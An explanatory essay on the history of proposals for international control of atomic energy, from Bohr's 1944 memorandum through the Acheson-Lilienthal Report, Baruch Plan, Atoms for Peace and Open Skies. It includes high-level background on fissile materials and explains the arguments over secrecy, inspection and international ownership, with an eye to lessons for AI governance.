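# International control of atomic energy, Atoms for Peace and Open Skies: what was proposed, what was achieved, and what it offers AI governance

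## Nuclear materials and the proposals from 1944 to today

International control of atomic energy was the 1940s term for placing atomic weapons, and the science, materials and industry behind them, under binding international rules or an international body. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr put the idea to the American and British governments in 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb exploded. In 1946 the United States proposed a full plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Later proposals were more limited. President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 offered nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully, and led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects civilian nuclear plants. His Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's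 territory. The idea was revived in a 1992 treaty, which both the United States and Russia have since left.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, estimated that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty that capped those two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the proposals of the 1940s for lessons about technologies such as artificial intelligence. They warned that the comparison is inexact in places, partly because private firms lead the development of AI, while states controlled and paid for early nuclear work.

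### Fission and the material for a bomb

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two smaller ones and releases energy, along with one or more neutrons that can split further nuclei. With enough uranium-235 packed closely together, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate and turns its heat into electricity. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies for about a millionth of a second, until the material blows itself apart.

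The number in "uranium-235" identifies an isotope, a variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons. Isotopes of the same element have nearly the same chemistry but can behave differently in a reactor or a bomb. Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, but uranium-238, by far the more common isotope, cannot. Plutonium-239, which exists in nature only in traces, can also sustain one. In arms control, "fissile material" means material that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with an increased share of uranium-235.

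Getting hold of fissile material is the hard part of making a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) called the material's scarcity the main constraint on building nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's course *Nuclear 101* ranks obtaining it as the biggest technical hurdle. Once the material is available, the design can be fairly simple. The Hiroshima bomb was a "gun-type" weapon, which brought two pieces of highly enriched uranium together at speed. Plutonium needs a more difficult design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of metal evenly from all sides, as in the Nagasaki bomb.

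The underlying physics was also not much of a secret. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, observed that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings. The report, written for the US State Department, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the work. Material is easier to control than knowledge because an inspector can weigh a canister of plutonium and seal it in a storeroom.

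### From the mine to the reactor or the bomb

Mined uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Two routes lead from there to a weapon.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate it from the heavier uranium-238, so plants have to use the small difference in weight. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators link large numbers of them in chains. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent, and weapon designers usually want more than 90 per cent, because a higher share allows a smaller bomb.

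The 20 per cent enrichment threshold is partly a convention. The appendix on fissile materials in Kristensen and Korda cites studies in which uranium enriched to only a little over 10 per cent could make a practical weapon, although the IAEA has historically treated 20 per cent as the threshold for direct use in weapons. This has some relevance today because the designers of several new small reactors want fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent.

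Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, a teaching page from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the step from natural uranium to reactor fuel as slow and costly, and the step from reactor fuel to 90 per cent as easier and quicker. Counting atoms helps explain why. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. An ideal plant that loses none of those seven must remove 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5 per cent, which leaves 140 atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it must remove only about 132 more. A country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working plant has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Analysts use "breakout time" to mean the time such a country would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon.

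Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, operators dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. This is easier in principle than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but operators must work by remote control behind heavy shielding because of the radiation.

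Engineers call the whole chain the nuclear fuel cycle. Its front end runs from the mine through enrichment to finished fuel, and its back end covers what happens to the fuel after it leaves the reactor. Enrichment and reprocessing most worry people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because these two steps can turn ordinary nuclear material into bomb material.

### Why the same plants serve power and weapons

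Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that an operator can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make highly enriched uranium for this purpose. Power reactors also inevitably produce plutonium. The plutonium in typical power-reactor fuel is 50 to 60 per cent plutonium-239, well below the 90 per cent or more that weapon designers prefer, but it would still work in a weapon, even one of a first-generation design. Reactors and enrichment plants are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and every country that operates either has some capacity to make material for a bomb.

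That capacity is a poor guide to intent. Japan has no nuclear weapons and owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium from its power programme, most of it stored in France and Britain. North Korea, with perhaps 60 warheads, has about 40 kilograms of plutonium and an uncertain amount of highly enriched uranium.

Officials saw the difficulty from the start. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech presenting the American proposal to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to produce a bomb from nothing. Once peaceful plants stood in many countries and the basic information was common knowledge, he said, a government that seized such a plant might need only twelve months. A simple ban would have removed the danger but also the benefits. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the advocates of international control rejected a ban for that reason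 and looked for arrangements that would keep the civilian uses.

About 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium existed at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. For comparison, the IAEA sets its "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

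Only a small part of this material, about 10 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium and 165 tonnes of the plutonium, was under international safeguards or other outside monitoring. The IAEA uses "safeguards" to mean the accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material in civilian use, and they apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. Nearly all the unmonitored material belonged to states with nuclear weapons. It included more than 100 tonnes of British plutonium that Britain declares to be civilian.

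### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Plans for atomic energy have aimed to share knowledge, restrict materials, verify limits and reassure rivals through openness. A plan may have all four aims, but each can succeed or fail without the others.

A country can share knowledge with others, from basic physics to how a plant works, without handing over any material. When Acheson's committee forwarded the 1946 report to the Secretary of State, it treated disclosing information and transferring authority over physical things as separate matters, each with its own stages. Information about how to build the bomb would have been disclosed last.

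Restricting materials means preventing some parties from obtaining uranium, plutonium or the plants that process them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed the most sweeping restriction, under which an international agency would have owned or leased the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, which reactors can also turn into bomb material. A supplier can also impose a restriction without anyone else's agreement, for example by refusing to export a centrifuge.

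Verification means collecting and assessing evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement, so it requires an existing agreement. When IAEA inspectors account for plutonium in Japan, they check that it remains in peaceful use. They do not reduce the stock or assess whether Japan was wise to build it up.

States can be open with each other without agreeing to limit their weapons. Under Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, each side could have kept every weapon it had; the aim was to let each see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Bohr (1950) had gone further in *Bohr Letter to UN*, a public letter to the United Nations. He argued that only "full mutual openness" could create confidence and guarantee common security, and that a first move towards it would have to come before any agreement on control. Most governments have instead opened their facilities only as far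 as an agreed limit required.

The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946 and asked it for proposals on the exchange of basic scientific information, control to ensure peaceful use, the elimination of atomic weapons from national arsenals, and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". Elimination is a limit set at zero, which inspectors would then have to verify. The instructions covered most of the ideas above but omitted openness as a source of trust in its own right, which mattered most to Bohr.

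The aims can also work against each other. Sharing reactor technology increases the number of places where plutonium exists and inspectors have to go. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, counts India and Pakistan among the countries that received nuclear help for peaceful purposes and later built weapons.

### The main proposals in order of date

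The United Nations Security Council affected nearly all of these plans. Its five permanent members are China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds. Any one of them can veto a substantive resolution, so each can block United Nations sanctions or military action against itself or an ally, however clear the offence.

| Date | Proposal or agreement | What its sponsors asked | What happened |
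|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bohr's memorandum | Early agreement on control of the new "active materials", with no nation shut out of the peaceful industry | Roosevelt and Churchill refused in September 1944 |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | An Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities | Baruch took it as his starting point and changed it |
| June 1946 | Baruch Plan | The same kind of authority, with punishment that no veto could block | The Soviet Union abstained in the vote at the end of 1946, and the plan lapsed |
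| December 1953 | Atoms for Peace | Nuclear help in return for a promise of peaceful use, with an international agency to handle material | The United States shared reactor technology widely, and the agency followed in 1957 |
| July 1955 | Open Skies | American and Soviet exchange of military blueprints, and photography from the air | The Soviet Union refused |
| 1957 | IAEA | An agency to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that it stays peaceful | It operates today, without the powers of ownership planned in 1946 |
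| 1968 | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | States without nuclear weapons to forgo them and accept safeguards; all parties to pursue disarmament talks | Nearly every state joined; India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Signed 1992, in force 2002 | Treaty on Open Skies | Members to accept unarmed observation flights over their territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
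| 1997 | Additional Protocol | States to give IAEA inspectors more information and wider access | Most NPT members have adopted it, by choice |

Bohr's failure was also personal. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the bomb project, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project with a view to international control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

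The Baruch Plan had no real chance of being adopted by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948, according to OSTI's *international control*, a page of the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had offered a counter-proposal, the Gromyko Plan, under which countries would give up their atomic weapons before the system of control came into force.

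The later proposals are narrower, partly for physical reasons. In 1946 experts believed that uranium was rare, so an authority that owned the mines would control the whole supply. By the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found much more of it, and owning the world's mines no longer looked workable.

Politics also narrowed the field by splitting it in two. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, dates the split to the 1960s. Until then, planners had treated the growth of existing arsenals and the spread of weapons to new countries as one problem. Afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over their own missiles and nuclear tests, which was called arms control, while a separate set of diplomats and inspectors worked on non-proliferation, trying to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb.

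## Deciding what atomic knowledge to share

In a letter of 7 September 1944, Bohr reminded Roosevelt that the basic physics of fission could no longer be kept secret (printed in a Soviet physics journal in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people*, 1985). The American and British governments could still hide the progress of their project, the engineering of the plants that made fissile material, and the design of the weapon. After Hiroshima, people who argued about sharing "the atomic secret" often meant different items on that list.

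### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and went to England, where the British government told him about the bomb project. He set out his views for Roosevelt in a memorandum dated 3 July 1944. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from it.

Bohr argued that any lead in building the bomb would be temporary. The project was immense, but it had still proved far smaller than he might have expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the materials. Fear of being left behind had already pushed several countries into secret research, and he expected a far more dangerous competition after the war unless governments could see what the others were doing.

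Bohr wanted an exchange of information and "openness about industrial efforts including military preparations", in return for a guarantee of common security for every country. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he went further and proposed that everyone have full information about scientific discoveries and that every major technical enterprise, including military ones, be open to international control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in the New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr had been "quite absolute" about this. Openness would let governments check on each other, but Bohr also valued it as a test of sincerity, because a government that opened its factories would be making a major concession.

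The United States could begin talks without handing over a bomb design. Bohr suggested that governments need only discuss at first what each would do if the known prospects of atomic physics came true. Scientists who had worked together before the war could make the first informal contacts. Timing mattered more to him than the amount disclosed. He warned in 1945 that if the Americans waited until the weapon was finished, their approach might look like "an attempt at coercion".

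Bohr had asked for a universal agreement, but some of the officials involved misunderstood him badly. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, attended a White House meeting about Bohr later in September 1944. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded his impression that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace maintained by the British and Americans.

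Zaidi and Dafoe note that Bohr's 1944 memorandum did not specify the stages of control, the means of verification, or what would happen to raw materials and to existing plants and weapons. His 1945 memorandum left most of the technical detail to experts. By 1948, with the United Nations talks deadlocked, Bohr was urging the American Secretary of State to offer immediate steps towards openness. He thought the offer would do good even if the other side refused, because a refusal would amount to admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause.

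This was probably the weakest part of his case. A government that controlled what its citizens could read could probably bear that embarrassment. Bohr conceded in 1950 that openness would require greater changes in countries that were building new social structures in "temporary seclusion". His open letter did not appear in Russian until October 1985, according to *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985).

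### Sharing the science and keeping the engineering

Bush and James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, also expected secrecy to fail, but they wanted to share less. On 30 September 1944 they sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Two historians cited in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) say the two men wrote it out of alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that America and Britain could keep an atomic monopoly after the war.

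Bush and Conant estimated that another country could catch up within about four years, and they saw no way to monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing scientific information with every country while keeping manufacturing and military details secret. Under their plan, an international organisation would have had unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

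Those last two proposals conflict. An inspector who can go anywhere in an enrichment plant will learn a lot about how it works, so the owners must either give up some manufacturing secrets or restrict the inspector. The line between science and manufacture also doesn't reliably separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge, because reactor engineering has both civilian and military uses.

The proposal never reached Roosevelt. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on the bomb and on postwar policy. Bush and Conant favoured a free exchange of scientific information. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb and that the United States should enjoy its advantage. In June the committee recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the weapon and perhaps suggest later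 talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Minutes signed by Bundy and Makins show that British and American advisers had prepared a refusal in case Stalin asked for more. Stalin, who had already learned about the bomb from Soviet spies, did not ask.

Stimson had advised Truman at Potsdam to go slowly, doubting that any control system could rely on a police state. By September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that demanding internal reform in Russia first would only cause resentment. He also thought that continuing to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would drive the Soviets to an all-out effort to build their own. He estimated that they would need between four and twenty years,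 but thought the exact time mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded. He admitted that his approach might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner.

Stimson proposed that the United States stop improving and manufacturing bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It might also impound its existing bombs, with all three governments promising not to use one unless all agreed, and the three might share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of later work. Stimson wanted a direct American offer to Moscow, backed by Britain, because he believed the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously. His memorandum contains no provision for checking that anyone had stopped work, so his plan relied on trust more than Bohr's and Bush's did.

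Truman's cabinet discussed the question on 21 September. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson, but Truman did not make the direct offer. In November, he and the British and Canadian prime ministers declared that they favoured exchanging basic science but would withhold detailed industrial knowledge until enforceable safeguards existed. Bush proposed disclosure in stages the same month.

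Truman had little public support for going further. Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret with other countries, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Even advocates of radical change disagreed about who should receive the secret. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that Albert Einstein wanted to give it to a world government and opposed giving it to either the United Nations or the Soviet Union.

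### The Smyth Report and the 1946 Act

The United States had already published a good deal by then. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the War Department released a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the physics and described the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out the design of the bomb and most of the manufacturing detail. The British government issued its own account the same day, published as H.M. Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945) and sold to the public for fourpence.

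Groves approved *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* partly to set a limit on what project scientists could say. They could talk about what was in it, but they risked prosecution if they said more. This official limit replaced an informal one. The report recounts that American scientists voluntarily held back papers on fission early in the war. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded from this that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

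The Smyth Report told other countries which methods had worked, sparing them some dead ends, and Soviet publishers soon issued a translation. But a group of Chicago scientists, in a statement that appeared in Time's *Heads Up*, argued that the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible, which Hiroshima had already revealed.

Congress then moved sharply towards secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a category of "restricted data" covering the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone worked it out, and stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanges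 with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

The ban was hard to reconcile with American diplomacy. In the letter forwarding the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, Acheson's committee had written that other governments would need some undisclosed information during negotiations just to judge whether the proposals could work. Negotiators needed to share some technical knowledge to obtain the safeguards that Congress required before industrial knowledge could be shared.

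News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States, which broke in February 1946, had helped to create this mood. Zaidi and Dafoe report that public support for international control fell, that Groves may have leaked the story, and that he later played down the importance of the spying. Many scientists disliked the new restrictions. In January 1947 the International Committee of Scientific Unions demanded the immediate removal of those left over from the war, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Scientific Exchange* (1947).

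### Whether secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant's estimate was about right, and Groves's was sixteen years too long.

Secrecy had not even hidden the project from the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates Soviet awareness of it to 1942. Truman learnt its full scope only after he became president in April 1945. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, independently passed information about the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and Fuchs's account was detailed. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American design used at Nagasaki.

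Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If that is right, design secrets had some value, and perfect security might have delayed the first Soviet test until 1950 or 1951. It would not have produced the twenty-year monopoly that Groves expected. Soviet scientists were capable of designing a bomb themselves, and even with the spies' information they had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Soviet teams took about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds from defeated Germany, which helped them start their first reactor in December 1946.

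Secrecy also caused problems within the United States. In Oppenheimer's account, the early American effort consisted of committees "so secret from one another that they could make little progress". Zaidi and Dafoe write that, in late 1944 and early 1945, security rules prevented Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from effectively challenging Groves's timetable. By early 1946 Groves had persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Even the military lacked basic facts. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that 196 atomic bombs would be needed, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

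This largely vindicates Bohr on the futility of a monopoly. His larger claim, that early openness would have prevented an arms race, is much harder to support. Stalin knew that his allies were building the bomb and hiding it from him, so their silence probably made him trust them somewhat less and concealed little. But he accelerated his own programme once he had seen the weapon used, and nothing in his conduct suggests that he would have opened Soviet military plants in return for an earlier conversation. Bohr himself wrote in September 1944 that any leak about American success, however slight, had probably intensified work elsewhere. An official announcement could have had the same effect unless an agreement quickly followed.

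### The 1954 Act and the Geneva conference

By the early 1950s Britain and the Soviet Union had the bomb, and several countries were building research reactors. By keeping all reactor technology secret, the United States was losing business and influence without preserving a monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept weapon design secret but let private companies own reactors under licence and gain access to restricted data. It also allowed the government to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that signed an agreement for cooperation, which made reactor exports possible.

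The largest release came a year later, at the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which the United Nations held in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. Roughly 1,400 delegates from 73 countries attended, and participants submitted more than 1,000 papers. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, presided. The Americans flew in a small working reactor and showed it to the public, while the Soviet delegation described the 5-megawatt power station opened at Obninsk in 1954. Delegates also compared measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei split. Their governments had made these measurements separately and in secret, and the figures agreed closely.

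This let many scientists speak to colleagues on the other side for the first time in a decade. The exchange continued at a second conference in 1958, when governments released much of their research on fusion power. The trust this built seems to have had little effect on military policy. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from more than 100 warheads in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Bohr had asked both governments to open the military parts of their programmes, but they had opened only the parts they wanted to display.

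The Soviet Union came closer to his idea in the 1980s. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading adviser on nuclear arms control, with several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that exposed Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence work to international scrutiny. Von Hippel argues that these initiatives helped to end the arms race. But they depended on a Soviet leader who wanted openness, so they are better evidence that openness can reinforce political change than that it can start it.

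The Geneva papers had a more lasting effect on the spread of technical knowledge. Enrichment methods remained largely secret, but American and French papers described the chemistry of reprocessing, including PUREX, the solvent process that became the standard way to separate plutonium. India used PUREX in the plant it opened at Trombay in the mid-1960s, which separated the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion. The papers alone did not make that possible, since Indian engineers also had foreign training and a reactor supplied by Canada, and other countries had already worked out reprocessing for themselves. Still, publication made reprocessing easier to learn, and governments could not take the papers back later in the way they could withhold fuel.

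## Choosing between inspection and international ownership

By January 1946 the American government had promised to seek international control but had not decided what it would involve. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out what safeguards the United States should demand. Bush, Conant and Groves sat on it with John McCloy, a lawyer who had served in the War Department. They decided they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and on 23 January they asked a board of five consultants to devise one. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and power stations. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

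The board worked almost full time for seven weeks and visited Los Alamos and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Barnard and colleagues recalled that they had started with very different views and had expected only to list options. They unanimously concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic industries. They wanted an international body to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry.

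### The case against inspection alone

The usual proposal in 1945 was that nations would develop atomic energy for themselves, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors to check that they were keeping the promise. The board first tried to make this work.

The first difficulty was that reactors and enrichment plants have both civilian and military uses. An inspector who finds a reactor learns little about whether its owner is breaking the agreement, and has to find out what the owner intends to do with the plutonium. The owner can also change its plans after the inspection without building a new facility.

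Inspectors would have to watch every stage of every possible route from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would need to understand the plants as well as the operators did. They would also have to keep up with new methods, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. The board thought that only people doing research themselves could manage this, and that such people would not want the job. It wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that policing and auditing offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It expected the work to attract the kind of men who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads.

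The number of inspectors was also a problem. The report cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by pumping gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question employees of any rank, and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. Some officials would bribe or threaten inspectors, or be accused of it, and each incident could become a quarrel between governments.

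The board gave most weight to national rivalry. A large atomic industry would also serve as a military reserve, so every government would want one and would suspect its neighbours' reasons for wanting one. That suspicion would give governments a motive to start secret programmes. The board expected competition for uranium to be fiercer than competition for oil already was, and believed that no amount of technical skill could make inspection work under such pressure.

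The figure of 300 came without a calculation and applied to one very large kind of plant. The staffing argument shows that inspection would be costly and unpleasant, but not that it would fail, and IAEA inspectors have since spent decades working in plants that governments and companies own. Rivalry is a more serious objection, but it also counts against the board's alternative. Two governments that distrusted each other too much to rely on inspectors might also refuse to share ownership. The board answered that shared ownership would remove the competition that caused the distrust. This could only apply to distrust over atomic energy, and by March 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were also quarrelling about Iran, Germany and eastern Europe.

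### Dangerous and safe activities

The board proposed that only an international agency be allowed to mine uranium. Under the usual proposal, a country could mine uranium so long as it did not use it for bombs. Under the board's plan, any mine the agency did not run would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The same applied to a reactor that made plutonium. Other governments would no longer have to prove a motive, and it is much easier to notice a prohibited plant than to detect misuse inside a permitted one.

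An international monopoly over everything atomic would have caused much of the same resentment as mass inspection, so the board divided atomic activities into dangerous and safe ones. It called an activity dangerous if the installation, as built or after subtle alterations, solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: obtaining raw material, producing enough fissile material of suitable quality, or turning that material into a bomb. An activity was safe if, with a little supervision, it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended.

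| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium by any method then known | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces bomb material, or could after minor changes |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Solves the problem of using the material |
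| Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and technology | Safe | Involves no significant bomb material |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Involves too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with no other uranium or thorium inside | Safe if supervised | Uses up its fuel without making more |

"Denatured" fuel was fissile material mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The board admitted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the power reactors, which might produce between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts, were a marginal case. To make bombs from one, a country would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturing isotope from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The board thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons.

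National power reactors would also have depended on the international agency for their fuel. The agency's plants would have generated about one kilowatt as a by-product for every kilowatt the fuel later produced in a national reactor, so about half of the world's atomic power would have remained an international monopoly.

The board expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the technology changed. It wanted the agency to keep reviewing the line, which was another reason for the agency to have good scientists.

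### The Atomic Development Authority

The board called its agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, and hold the stocks. It would also build and run the world's enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and in time take over the American ones. Governments would apply to it for licences to carry out safe activities and would lease their fuel from it. The authority would approve the design of each power reactor. The board suggested making the iron or lead parts inside impossible to remove, so that nobody could replace them with uranium.

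The authority would do its own research, including on atomic explosives. The board thought nobody yet knew what atomic weapons might become, and that the people responsible for preventing atomic war should be the first to find out.

Much of the inspection would happen during other work. Geologists surveying a region for ore could notice an illegal mine, and engineers advising the operators of a licensed reactor could see whether anyone had altered it. A country that leased fuel would have to let the engineers in. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* limits systematic, large-scale inspection to raw materials. If the authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to grant access. The board admitted that this idea raised many questions, and an obvious one is what would happen if the state refused.

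The authority would also distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. The board acknowledged that other countries' only protection was American goodwill or a secret programme of their own. The authority would therefore place the dangerous plants to maintain a strategic balance, even if other countries needed the electricity more. Each host country could choose the site within its borders and would take over the electricity as it left the plant.

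### If a state seized its plants

Suppose the authority is fully established and two rival states each host an enrichment plant, several plutonium reactors and a modest stock of material. One of them sends soldiers into the plants on its territory. The board expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token, so the authority cannot stop them.

If a state sent soldiers to seize the international authority's plants, other governments would know at once. The soldiers would expel the authority's staff or prevent them from reporting, and the state could not claim to be running the plants for peaceful purposes because it would have no right to run them at all. If the state had owned the plants, it could have kept operating them and quietly diverted some of the output while other governments argued over whether a discrepancy in the accounts was an error.

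A state that seized the plants on its soil would not have a bomb yet. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that it would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. Other countries could use that time to apply pressure or to attack, alone or together. A rival could also seize the plants on its own soil and start making weapons, so the first state would gain only a short lead. This mattered because the report required any adequate plan to leave a country such as the United States relatively secure even if everything collapsed.

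The warning could be shorter than a year. A government that had secretly designed a bomb and prepared the workshops could move faster, and a rival that had kept the rules would start behind it. The estimate was of the time needed to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and the first few might be ready sooner. In a crisis, each host country would have a reason to seize the plants on its soil before its rival seized its own. A country with no plants on its soil could not do the same and would depend on its allies.

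The board also did not settle who would organise a joint response. Baruch's version of the plan tried to settle this by removing the veto over punishment.

### Whether denaturing would work

The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and denaturing attracted much attention. The board had written that denatured material was unusable for effective explosives by any known method unless someone removed the added isotope, which would take complex plants and considerable skill. The board could not explain the technical details because they were secret, and some readers thought denaturing offered more safety than it did.

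Groves called together twelve scientists from the bomb project to correct the misunderstanding. They included Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board, and Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium. The State Department issued their statement on 9 April, and it now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The scientists explained that removing the added isotope would take a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. They estimated that building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years.

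If the plants already existed, the delay would be only "some months". The scientists thought it unwise to count on a delay of even a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also conceded that some denatured materials could still be made into weapons, although much less effective ones. They expected denaturing to help as part of the whole plan but not to be enough on its own.

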